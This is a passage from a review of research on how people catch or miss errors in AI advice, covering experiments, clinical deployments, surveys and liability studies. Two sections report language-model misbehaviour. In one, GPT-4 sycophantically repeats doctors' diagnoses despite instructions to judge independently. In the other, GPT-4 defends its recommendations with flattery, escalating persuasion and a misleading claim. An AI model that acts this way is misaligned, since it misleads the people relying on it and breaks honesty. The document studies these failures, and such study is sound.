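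Readers also differ in what they can check. The step-by-step text mostly cited symptoms and scan results already in the case description, and specialists could judge whether those fitted the diagnosis. The short texts on chest X-rays referred to features of the image, which students and general doctors find harder to assess. Less experienced readers also have more to gain from the verdict itself. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a 2026 study in which an AI system most improved the accuracy of less experienced readers of brain scans and helped expert neuroradiologists only marginally. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that AI markings on chest X-rays significantly helped doctors from other specialties but not radiologists. Explanations may therefore be most persuasive to less experienced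 readers, who benefit most when the advice is right but are least able to tell when it is wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues assigned radiologists to the formats at random, so expertise does not explain why the list did so much worse than the steps. Both formats gave reasons and were about 200 words long. The difference could come from completeness, ranking or the particular cases that GPT-4 got wrong, and the published results cannot separate these possible causes.

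The findings on comparison images are also hard to reconcile. In Solomon and colleagues' study, participants did at least as well with example images as with heat maps, but the 220 physicians did worse with a comparison image than with a box when the advice was right. The boxes may have marked the right place more reliably than the heat maps, because radiologists drew the boxes by hand and a program generated the heat maps. Solomon and colleagues' participants also saw four example images, while the physicians saw only one.

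Most of these experiments changed the verdict along with the explanation or included very few wrong verdicts. To settle the question, researchers would need to keep each patient's diagnosis the same, vary only the reasons, and include perhaps as many wrong diagnoses as right ones. That would make the AI unrealistically inaccurate, and readers who noticed might become more suspicious than they would be at work. Kayser and colleagues chose an accuracy of 70% as a compromise.

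## Experiments on asking the AI back

A written explanation stays the same whatever its reader knows. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis may want to ask why the AI ruled out another disease, or to mention a symptom it overlooked, as surgeons do with radiologists at case conferences. Researchers have built AI systems that allow this kind of exchange. Some systems answer the user's follow-up questions, and some question the user. Others compare their reasons with the user's point by point, withhold the verdict, or present arguments for more than one answer. Their effects on whether people catch errors have varied widely.

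### Follow-up questions about the verdict

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the verdict. The others could also examine it with five tools, which showed, for example, the details of the application that had counted most or the smallest change that would reverse the verdict.

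One of these groups used the tools through a dashboard, and another through a scripted chat with buttons. A third had a version of that chat that steered them towards the details they had given as reasons for their first answer. The last group could type any question to GPT-4, which ran the tools and explained the results.

| What participants had | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Average time |
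|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

All four ways of examining the verdict made people abandon right answers more often. People with the free chat did so most, and they took almost three times as long as people who saw only the verdict. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (62 to 67%) because people with explanations also accepted more right advice. Each participant could have seen only about three wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough, but the drop from 57% to 11% is much too large to be chance.

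He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this idea, the details that free-chat users called most important to their decisions matched the AI's ranking less closely than those named by people with the dashboard or the scripted chats.

The kind of answer the tools gave may also have mattered. All five described how the AI had reached its verdict, and none supplied new evidence about the applicant. A user who learns that the AI gave most weight to credit history still can't tell whether it is right about this applicant. By Fok and Weld's standard, such answers do little to help the user verify the verdict. An AI that answered questions with outside evidence might do better, since links to sources made people more selective in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

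### Questions from the AI

Many chatbots now ask a question or two before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the way people check the answer. Their 180 participants each handled three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then read a prepared plan of about 200 words for each decision. One of the three plans met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

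In the smart lock scenario, the lock had to be installed within a week. The AI asked whether the user would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. For users who preferred to do it themselves, the faulty plan matched that preference but listed a delivery time of two weeks.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
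| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The gap in acceptance between right and faulty plans was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. With questions, people accepted more plans but were not noticeably better at telling right ones from faulty ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the plans suited people better, and requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of plans to 11%. But a better fit does not justify accepting a plan that breaks a requirement.

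People were especially likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the AI had asked about. They accepted 60% of faulty plans when the error was in one of those parts and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or that people may relax when they see their own choice in the text. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Similarly, an AI in a clinic might ask whether a patient prefers tablets or injections, then recommend a tablet that interacts badly with another drug. A doctor who sees that the recommendation matches the preference may not check for interactions.

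Participants who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. Their trust in the AI did not differ detectably from the other group's, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

These questions only collected preferences, but an AI can also use questions to make people examine an argument. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and others in which questions designed to prompt reasoning made people better at recognising flawed claims.

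### Comparing reasons point by point

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, designed a system that looks for the exact points on which a person and an AI disagree. Their 153 participants had all been admitted to a graduate programme in the United States, and they predicted whether a university would accept each of four applicants. One group decided alone. Another made a prediction, then saw the AI's prediction and how much each part of the application had contributed to it. The third group discussed the case with the AI in these steps:

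1. The person moves a slider for each part of the application, such as grades or recommendation letters, to indicate how much it raises or lowers the applicant's chances.
2. The AI displays its own scores next to the person's and points out large differences. For grades, the AI might have +13 percentage points and the person −5.
3. The person defends their score or questions the AI's. A language model, GPT-3.5, writes the replies, using figures from a separate prediction model and its training data.
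4. Either side can change its score, and the overall predictions change with it.
5. The person moves on to another point or makes the final decision.

A formula determines how far the AI moves. In it, S (from 0 to 1) is the strength of the person's argument, which the language model rates on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. U (also from 0 to 1) is the AI's uncertainty.

AI's new score = [(1 − U) × AI's old score + S × person's score] ÷ (1 − U + S)

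Suppose the AI's uncertainty is 0.2. If the person argues for −5 with a strength of 0.6, the AI's score for grades falls from +13 to about +5. An argument with a strength of 0.1 lowers it only to +11. The formula never moves the AI away from the person's view. A clear, well-organised argument for a mistaken score moves the AI as far as an equally good argument for a correct one. One participant wondered whether the AI had changed its opinion because of the argument or "because it was programmed to do so".

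The discussions reduced overreliance. Participants followed 47% of wrong predictions after a discussion and 65% when they saw only the AI's reasons. They rejected correct predictions about equally often (32% and 29%). Accuracy was 59.8% with discussion and 52.4% with reasons alone. People who decided without AI had an accuracy between these two figures, which did not differ significantly from that of people who had discussions.

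Ma and colleagues chose applicants who were hard to judge, so the AI was right only about half the time. On a broader set of applicants it was right 80% of the time. If people followed right and wrong predictions on that set as often as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be 65% with discussion and 64% without. The benefit would disappear if the AI were right about 86% of the time, because rejecting its rarer mistakes would no longer make up for the few extra right predictions that people rejected after discussion. This estimate is rough, since people's reliance on the AI would probably change with its accuracy, but it supports the researchers' view that discussion suits cases that are difficult for both people and the AI.

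Some participants used the display to detect bias. The AI added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for those from Asia. Of the 48 people in the discussion group, 15 noticed biases in the AI's opinions, and one asked why being Asian and studying engineering counted as negatives. In the crisis-call experiment, a bare recommendation gave people no such clue. But the group without discussion could also see how much each part of the application had contributed, so the display may have mattered more than the conversation.

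The study also cannot show which step reduced overreliance. People in the discussion group had to score every part of the application before they saw the AI's view, and this may have given them firmer opinions. Afterwards, the median participant in that group closed 8.5% of the gap between their own prediction and the AI's, compared with 54% in the group that only saw reasons.

### Who gives an opinion first

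Doctors usually form a view before they ask a colleague, and they can do the same with an AI system. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with one in which the AI answers first. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first and pasted those answers into the chat with the case. The AI then gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's answers and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors in both groups could continue the conversation.

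Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did significantly better, by about nine points. The AI by itself scored 87%.

The 75% score without AI came from the first answers of doctors who later consulted the AI, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from simply looking at the case again. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of these cases and fell in 8%. The trial did not report separately how doctors responded to right and wrong advice, so higher scores do not show that they had become more selective.

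A third of the doctors who answered before the AI did asked it nothing further, compared with 11% of those who saw its answer first. The comparison the AI had already written may have answered the first group's questions. All the doctors who asked nothing still changed some of their answers, so the invitation to discuss did not contribute to those changes.

### When the AI gives in

When the doctor went first, the AI did not always analyse the case independently, even though the researchers had told it to do so and to disregard the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first. A doctor who sees their own diagnosis on the AI's list may take it as independent confirmation when the AI has only repeated it.

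Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. Everett and colleagues link it to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers, because people tend to rate agreement highly. The overlap in their trial made the AI's list less useful as a second opinion, but it doesn't prove that sycophancy led the AI to add wrong diagnoses, since some of the doctors' suggestions were surely good.

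Sycophancy can also make a model withdraw a correct verdict when a user objects. How much the user can learn from a withdrawal depends on how often the model withdraws correct verdicts and how often it withdraws wrong ones. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right in 80 of 100 cases. The user challenges every verdict with the same words, such as "I don't think that's right." The rates below are invented.

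| Model | Right verdicts withdrawn | Wrong verdicts withdrawn | Share of withdrawn verdicts that were wrong | Right final answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives in | 0% | 0% | none withdrawn | 80 |
| Gives in evenly | 60% | 60% | 12 of 60 (20%) | 44 |
| Slightly selective | 50% | 70% | 14 of 54 (26%) | 54 |
| Highly selective | 10% | 70% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 86 |

With the model that gives in evenly, a withdrawn verdict is no more likely to have been wrong than any other. The user has learned nothing, and will be right in only 44 cases if they accept the model's final answer each time. The general rule is

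odds that a withdrawn verdict was wrong = odds before the challenge × (share of wrong verdicts withdrawn ÷ share of right verdicts withdrawn).

A withdrawn verdict is therefore evidence of an error only if the model withdraws wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Even then, the evidence may be too weak to justify switching answers. The slightly selective model's withdrawals are a reason to check again, but a user who switched every time would still do much worse than one who never asked. With these numbers, switching improves accuracy only if the model withdraws wrong verdicts more than four times as often as right ones.

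Users can't tell from a single conversation how often an AI withdraws right and wrong verdicts when challenged. A developer could estimate both rates by challenging many verdicts of each kind with identical words. In practice, people with relevant knowledge will challenge wrong verdicts more often, so more of the withdrawals will be justified. This improvement comes from the users' own suspicions about which verdicts are wrong.

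A specific challenge is also easier to assess than a general one. In one of the trial's cases, the AI stated that the patient had a fever. The doctor objected that the case description did not say so. The AI agreed and noted that the measured temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold for a fever. The correction was sound, and the doctor could confirm it by rereading the case, without relying on the AI's agreement.

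### When the AI defends a wrong answer

A model can also fail by producing persuasive defences of its mistakes. Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes research in which Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

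When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their judgement and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

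An AI can politely agree with a user's objection without changing its recommendation. A reply that begins "You are correct in your assessment" sounds like a concession, but the user still has to check whether the recommendation is different.

Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and that the business problem may not have a correct answer, in which case a firm defence is not necessarily an error. Someone who asks a model to justify its answer should also expect arguments for it. Walsh does not say how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of GPT-4's arguments, so the study is better evidence of how GPT-4 argued than of how much harm its arguments did.

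If a model defends right and wrong answers equally well, users learn as little when it stands by an answer as when it gives in. Randazzo and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic answers. They also suggest that organisations use separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. These precautions are reasonable, but the article does not report a test of them.

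The timing of the user's opinion could explain why GPT-4 deferred to doctors but resisted consultants. The doctors gave their diagnoses before GPT-4 answered, while the consultants objected to a recommendation it had already made. Hila Lifshitz, one of Randazzo's co-authors, similarly describes GPT-4 as anchoring on the user's first message and becoming more persuasive when challenged. The tasks and instructions also differed, and newer models may behave differently. Until someone has tested a particular system, users can protect themselves by asking for its verdict before giving their own opinion, and by challenging it with facts they can check elsewhere.

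### Making people think before they accept

Some designers add friction, meaning deliberate effort, to keep people from accepting an AI's verdict too easily. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* criticises what researchers call the oracular model, in which a medical AI gives a single recommendation and an explanation meant to persuade. Fregosi argues that doctors who use such systems every day may reason less for themselves and feel less responsible for their diagnoses. Explanations can make this worse, because people may trust a system more once they think they can see how it works, even when its advice is wrong. Fregosi's group at the University of Milano-Bicocca also found that misleading explanations led people to make worse decisions when the AI's advice was right.

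The best-known kind of friction is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a verdict. The system may require them to commit to an answer first, or it may delay the verdict. Ma and colleagues report that people relied less on AI in earlier studies of these methods, but that the methods can also lead people to reject correct advice.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's verdict does not by itself prevent overreliance. Everyone in the loan experiment did this, and people with the free chat still abandoned most of their right answers. In the admissions experiment, people who saw only the AI's reasons had also committed first, and they followed 65% of wrong predictions. Neither experiment included a group that saw the verdict first, so committing may have helped somewhat. The trial with doctors compared the two orders and found no advantage in having the doctor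 go first.

Fregosi's alternative to the oracular model is the judicial protocol, in which the doctor, like a judge, sees two possible diagnoses for each case, each with a persuasive argument, and chooses between them. The arguments may come from one AI or from two that oppose each other. Fregosi plans a trial with at least 50 clinicians and medical students that includes five cases with two-sided arguments and five with a single recommendation that is right 80% of the time. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses and the two-sided format to give doctors a stronger sense of responsibility.

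Arithmetic supports the first of these predictions. A doctor who always follows the single recommendation will be right 80% of the time. To match that, a doctor who hears both sides must choose the correct side in 80% of cases, even though the designers made both arguments persuasive. The trial also guarantees that one of the two diagnoses is correct. If a real system included the correct diagnosis in only 90% of its pairs, the doctor would have to choose correctly in 89% of the pairs that contained it, because both options would be wrong in the rest. The radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses faced a similar problem when the right one was missing.

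People who consult several AI systems can also get conflicting advice without anyone having designed it that way. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make 50 predictions each about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one for income (73.7% vs. 70.6%) and dating (68% vs. 64%), but not detectably so for reoffending. Five advisers gave no further benefit.

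The table compares cases where all three AIs agreed with cases where one dissented.

| Task | Switched to right majority advice: all agree → one dissents | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all agree → one dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% → 46% | 21% → 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% → 31% | 42% → 75% |
| Dating | 59% → 37% | 32% → 65% |

When one AI dissented, people resisted wrong advice much more often, but they also took right advice much less often. Following the majority less can be sensible when an adviser dissents, because the majority is then more likely to be wrong. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, they are right in 93% of the cases where all three agree, but the majority is right in only 70% of the cases where one dissents. Real AI systems often share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this. Tsuchiya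 and Baba did not assign disagreement at random, and the AIs may have disagreed mostly on harder cases. When five advisers split three to two, people's final answers were not detectably better than their first ones.

Discussing a decision with the AI takes time, and people do not always like it. The typical decision in the admissions experiment took 236 seconds with discussion and 33 seconds with the AI's reasons alone. At those rates, a caseworker with 40 cases a day would spend more than two and a half hours on them with discussion and 22 minutes with reasons alone. Of the 48 participants who had discussions, 43 said the discussions helped them make better-informed decisions. Even so, this group trusted the AI less than people who only saw its reasons, and was less satisfied than people who had no AI.

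The clarifying questions instead made people more satisfied and led them to check less. A company that chooses between designs by customer satisfaction could therefore choose the one that makes errors easier to miss.

Starting a discussion only when the person and the AI disagree would save time on most cases and draw attention to the points in dispute, but cases where both had made the same mistake would get no discussion.

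## Surveys and observation of AI systems in use

Participants in most of these experiments used an AI system for about an hour and had no other work to do. Doctors who use one every day learn how it tends to behave, have other patients waiting and can be sued for their mistakes. Surveys, observation and records capture these conditions better, but they seldom show whether a particular verdict was right.

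### A detector that radiologists distrust

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 US radiologists who interpret scans sent from other sites. When they read head CT scans, they could see the output of a commercial AI tool that marks suspected bleeding inside the skull, but they still made the diagnosis themselves.

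| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The AI correctly identifies most haemorrhages | 32% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 51% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |
| After a negative result, I tend to look less thoroughly than usual | 6% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 31% |
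| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle haemorrhage on a busy shift | 35% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 11% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32% |

The tool can influence radiologists who don't trust it. Only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed with them, but almost a third said that false alarms made them doubt their own decisions, and a few wrote that the alarms led to extra consultations. Half of the respondents said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, so a radiologist who has overlooked a small bleed may feel surer that the scan is normal after seeing a negative result.

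The 6% who admitted to looking less thoroughly may be an underestimate. The survey was anonymous, but careless reading is embarrassing to report, and radiologists may not notice that they are spending a few seconds less on a scan. Del Gaizo and colleagues therefore treat their figure only as the share of radiologists who reported the habit. The fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues didn't rely on self-reports. It recorded what people opened, and found that those with explanations read less of the evidence. The radiologists' survey may also overstate dissatisfaction if those who disliked the tool were more likely to answer.

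### Why most alarms can be false

An AI system can classify most scans correctly even when most of the scans it flags are false alarms. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the system correctly classifies 90% of the scans with a bleed and 90% of those without one.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises an alarm | 27 | 97 | 124 |
| AI raises no alarm | 3 | 873 | 876 |
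| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The AI is right about 900 of the 1,000 scans, but only 27 of its 124 alarms (22%) are real. There are so many normal scans that mistakes on a tenth of them outnumber all the bleeds. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (s × p) ÷ [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)],

where p is the share of scans with a bleed, s is the share of bleeds the AI detects, and c is the share of normal scans it leaves unflagged. If the AI left 98% of normal scans unflagged, about 58% of its alarms would be real. With the original AI in a hospital where 20% of scans show a bleed, the share would be 69%. A tool that works well in one hospital can therefore seem useless in another. Del Gaizo and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this the accuracy paradox.

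Alarms on scans the radiologist read as normal are even less likely to be real. Suppose the radiologist alone would find 28 of the 30 bleeds and never mistake a normal scan for a bleed, and the AI flags both missed bleeds. Only two of the 99 alarms on scans that looked normal to the radiologist would then be real. It would be foolish to believe such an alarm without looking again, so the 3% in the survey is not in itself a sign of stubbornness. Looking again is still worthwhile if it is quick. At a minute each, the radiologist would spend about an hour and forty minutes per 1,000 scans to find the two missed bleeds.

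How the AI presents an alarm affects how long a radiologist takes to check it. Many respondents blamed false alarms on calcium deposits and image artefacts, which a radiologist can often recognise at a glance if the mark is in the right place. Some asked for more precise marks. Others complained that the result arrived after they had finished the report, so they had to reopen the case to check it. After dozens of false alarms, a radiologist may dismiss the two real ones just as quickly.

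### Who investigates a disagreement

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months and took notes on over 1,000 cases. Each department had its own AI tool, and none of the tools gave reasons. The radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result, which differed from theirs in most of the observed cases.

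| Department | Form of the AI verdict | Evidence available | Usual response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles on the CT scan | Hundreds of thin image slices, earlier scans | Investigated, then accepted or rejected |
| Breast | Shapes on the mammogram | Several views, earlier images, patient history | Glanced at the spot and dismissed it |
| Children's (bone age) | An age in years and months, already entered in the report | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked again and kept own answer |

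Only the chest radiologists regularly investigated the AI's results. They zoomed in on each circle it had drawn, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. A normal blood vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule ends abruptly, so a few seconds of scrolling could show which one the AI had circled. One radiologist was puzzled by three circles in places he had not marked. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

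Radiologists in the breast department each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each, and had come to see the AI's marks as extra work. The marks may also have addressed the wrong problem. Breast radiologists worried most about whether an abnormality was cancer, and a shape on the image gave them no new evidence on that question. For chest radiologists, who worried most about overlooking a nodule, a circle in an unexpected place was useful even without an explanation.

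The children's radiologists had less to check. If the AI reported an age of almost 10 and the radiologist thought 8 or 9, they could only compare the X-ray with the textbook again. They wanted to know whether the AI had relied on the wrist bones, which they considered less reliable than the fingers. The developers of the underlying algorithm could produce a map of the areas that most influenced its result, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Such a map might have answered the radiologists' question, although heat maps did little to expose errors in the chest X-ray experiments.

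Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' use of AI "engaged" and suggest that time pressure, the richness of the images and the AI's ability to reduce doubt explain the difference between departments. All three are plausible, but the departments also differed in their diseases and tools, so the study cannot separate the causes. It also lacked data on what patients turned out to have. Some quick dismissals were probably sound, as when a breast radiologist recognised a mass that had been there for years. The chest radiologists felt more certain after investigating, but the researchers could not tell whether they had become more accurate.

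### Colour-coded advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that grades how urgently a clinician should consider its advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who train for three years before a supervised internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. It ran whenever they finished an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

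- Green meant that the AI had no concerns.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could choose to read.
- Red meant a safety problem. A message appeared, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but was free to reject the advice.

An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda therefore made the new version automatic. When the AI's feedback came only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also had to relax the rules for red alerts, because the AI at first raised too many about gaps in the patient's history.

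Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had it. The share of visits in which clinicians' notes initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some problems. Some of this improvement could be in the notes rather than the care, since a missing temperature or blood pressure reading was enough to trigger a red alert. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study. The news site iAfrica reports two deaths during the study that reviewers thought might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

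In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Experts rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but the tool's benefit to patients remains uncertain.

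An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. The breakdown below comes from adding up the counts in the trial's flow diagram.

| Panel's view of the AI's advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

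Clinicians were somewhat selective. They rejected bad advice outright almost twice as often as good advice, but they fully followed about a fifth of each. Underreliance was much more common than overreliance, as clinicians rejected 206 pieces of good advice and fully followed nine pieces of bad advice. Forcing clinicians to acknowledge an alert ensured that it appeared in front of them, but most did not follow all of its recommendations.

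The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, including 214 of the 232 refusals. It may have been too harsh if the clinician knew something the reviewers did not, such as that the patient could not pay for a test. An alert can also recommend several things at once, only some of which are practical. Because the panel reviewed only red alerts, its figures exclude cases where the AI showed green and both it and the clinician were wrong.

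When the process works, the clinician may notice something by examining the patient again. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on another day and credited AI Consult. The sound gave her grounds for a referral that did not depend on the AI being right, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

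### What conversation logs record

The Kenyan tool recorded a clinician's response to every red alert. Chatbot logs cover far more people but record only what those people type. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly checked or challenged 30.3% of the claims and recommendations they replied to in publicly shared conversations, and 25.2% in a collection whose users had agreed to be recorded.

Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without a particular feature, adjusting for topic, model and answer length. A ratio of 2 in the table means that challenges (or checks), relative to acceptances, were twice as common after answers with the feature as after answers without it.

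| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Declines part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| States limits or conditions | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests checking elsewhere | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses strong confidence | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |

(The ratios for web addresses come from a model with less detailed adjustment for the AI system used.)

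Refusals had the strongest association with later challenges, but a user who objects to a refusal may just want the answer and may not have spotted an error. Uncertainty in the AI's answers made little difference overall, but in technical help, uncertain answers were followed by slightly more checking (a ratio of 1.08) and fewer challenges (0.86). A programmer who reads that a fix "may" work has a reason to ask what it depends on and less reason to say the answer is wrong.

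These are associations, and the features may be more common on disputed topics. The features of the answer were also weak predictors, scoring 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59. Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth had a check or challenge in more than 70% of those replies. Conversations this sceptical were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing tasks (5%), perhaps because errors in code are easy to notice when it fails to run.

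Users often had little to inspect. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some chatbots display sources separately, and the saved records may not include them, so the real gap is probably smaller.

The logs also omit much of the questioning that matters, including searches made elsewhere, clicks on sources and questions to colleagues. Biswas and Lin could include an answer only if the user replied, so someone who decided that the chatbot was wrong and closed the window is absent from the figures, but a user who "corrects" a true statement counts as challenging it. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its checking and challenging labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges it had missed. Most importantly for professional decisions, a person chatting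 at home rarely has to answer to anyone for accepting or rejecting the reply.

### Liability for disagreeing with the AI

A doctor has to answer for their decision, and the AI's verdict may become evidence against them. One radiologist in the haemorrhage survey wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me". An alarm that arrives after the radiologist has finished the report is especially awkward, because it creates a record of disagreement with a verdict the radiologist had no chance to consider.

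Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested whether jurors would hold such a disagreement against a radiologist. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality and were being sued, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. These are the results for the brain bleed.

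| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. The error rate in the third row is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong, 3 in 876 in the worked example above. Bernstein also told AJMC (2026) that people were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted the AI once they knew how often it erred. He suggests that people otherwise engage in "magical thinking about AI". For an alarm, the relevant figure is the share of alarms that are false, which was 78% in the example. A juror who knew this could understand why a careful radiologist might reject an alarm.

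The order of work also affected blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment by the same group in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it once before and once after, 53% did. A hospital could use this finding to protect its doctors, but a second reading takes time and does not guarantee a better decision. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when doctors answered before the AI did. Jurors who hear that a radiologist "reviewed the scan twice" also can't tell whether the second look was careful, as it was for the chest radiologists, or a glance, as it was for the breast radiologists.

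All of these participants read short invented cases alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and experts and then deliberate. In every case where the radiologist disagreed with the AI, the radiologist should have followed it. A doctor who correctly rejects a false alarm is unlikely to end up in court, so real jurors would rarely see the benefit of overriding the AI. An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults looked at doctors who follow AI advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports the experiment's conclusion that doctors who accept AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many assume.

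These results give doctors a reason to go along with an AI they believe is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. In the worked example, a radiologist who ordered another test after every conflicting alarm would test 99 patients to find two bleeds. The records would show almost perfect agreement with the AI, even if the radiologist had doubted nearly all of those alarms.

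## What law, design frameworks and developers' rules require

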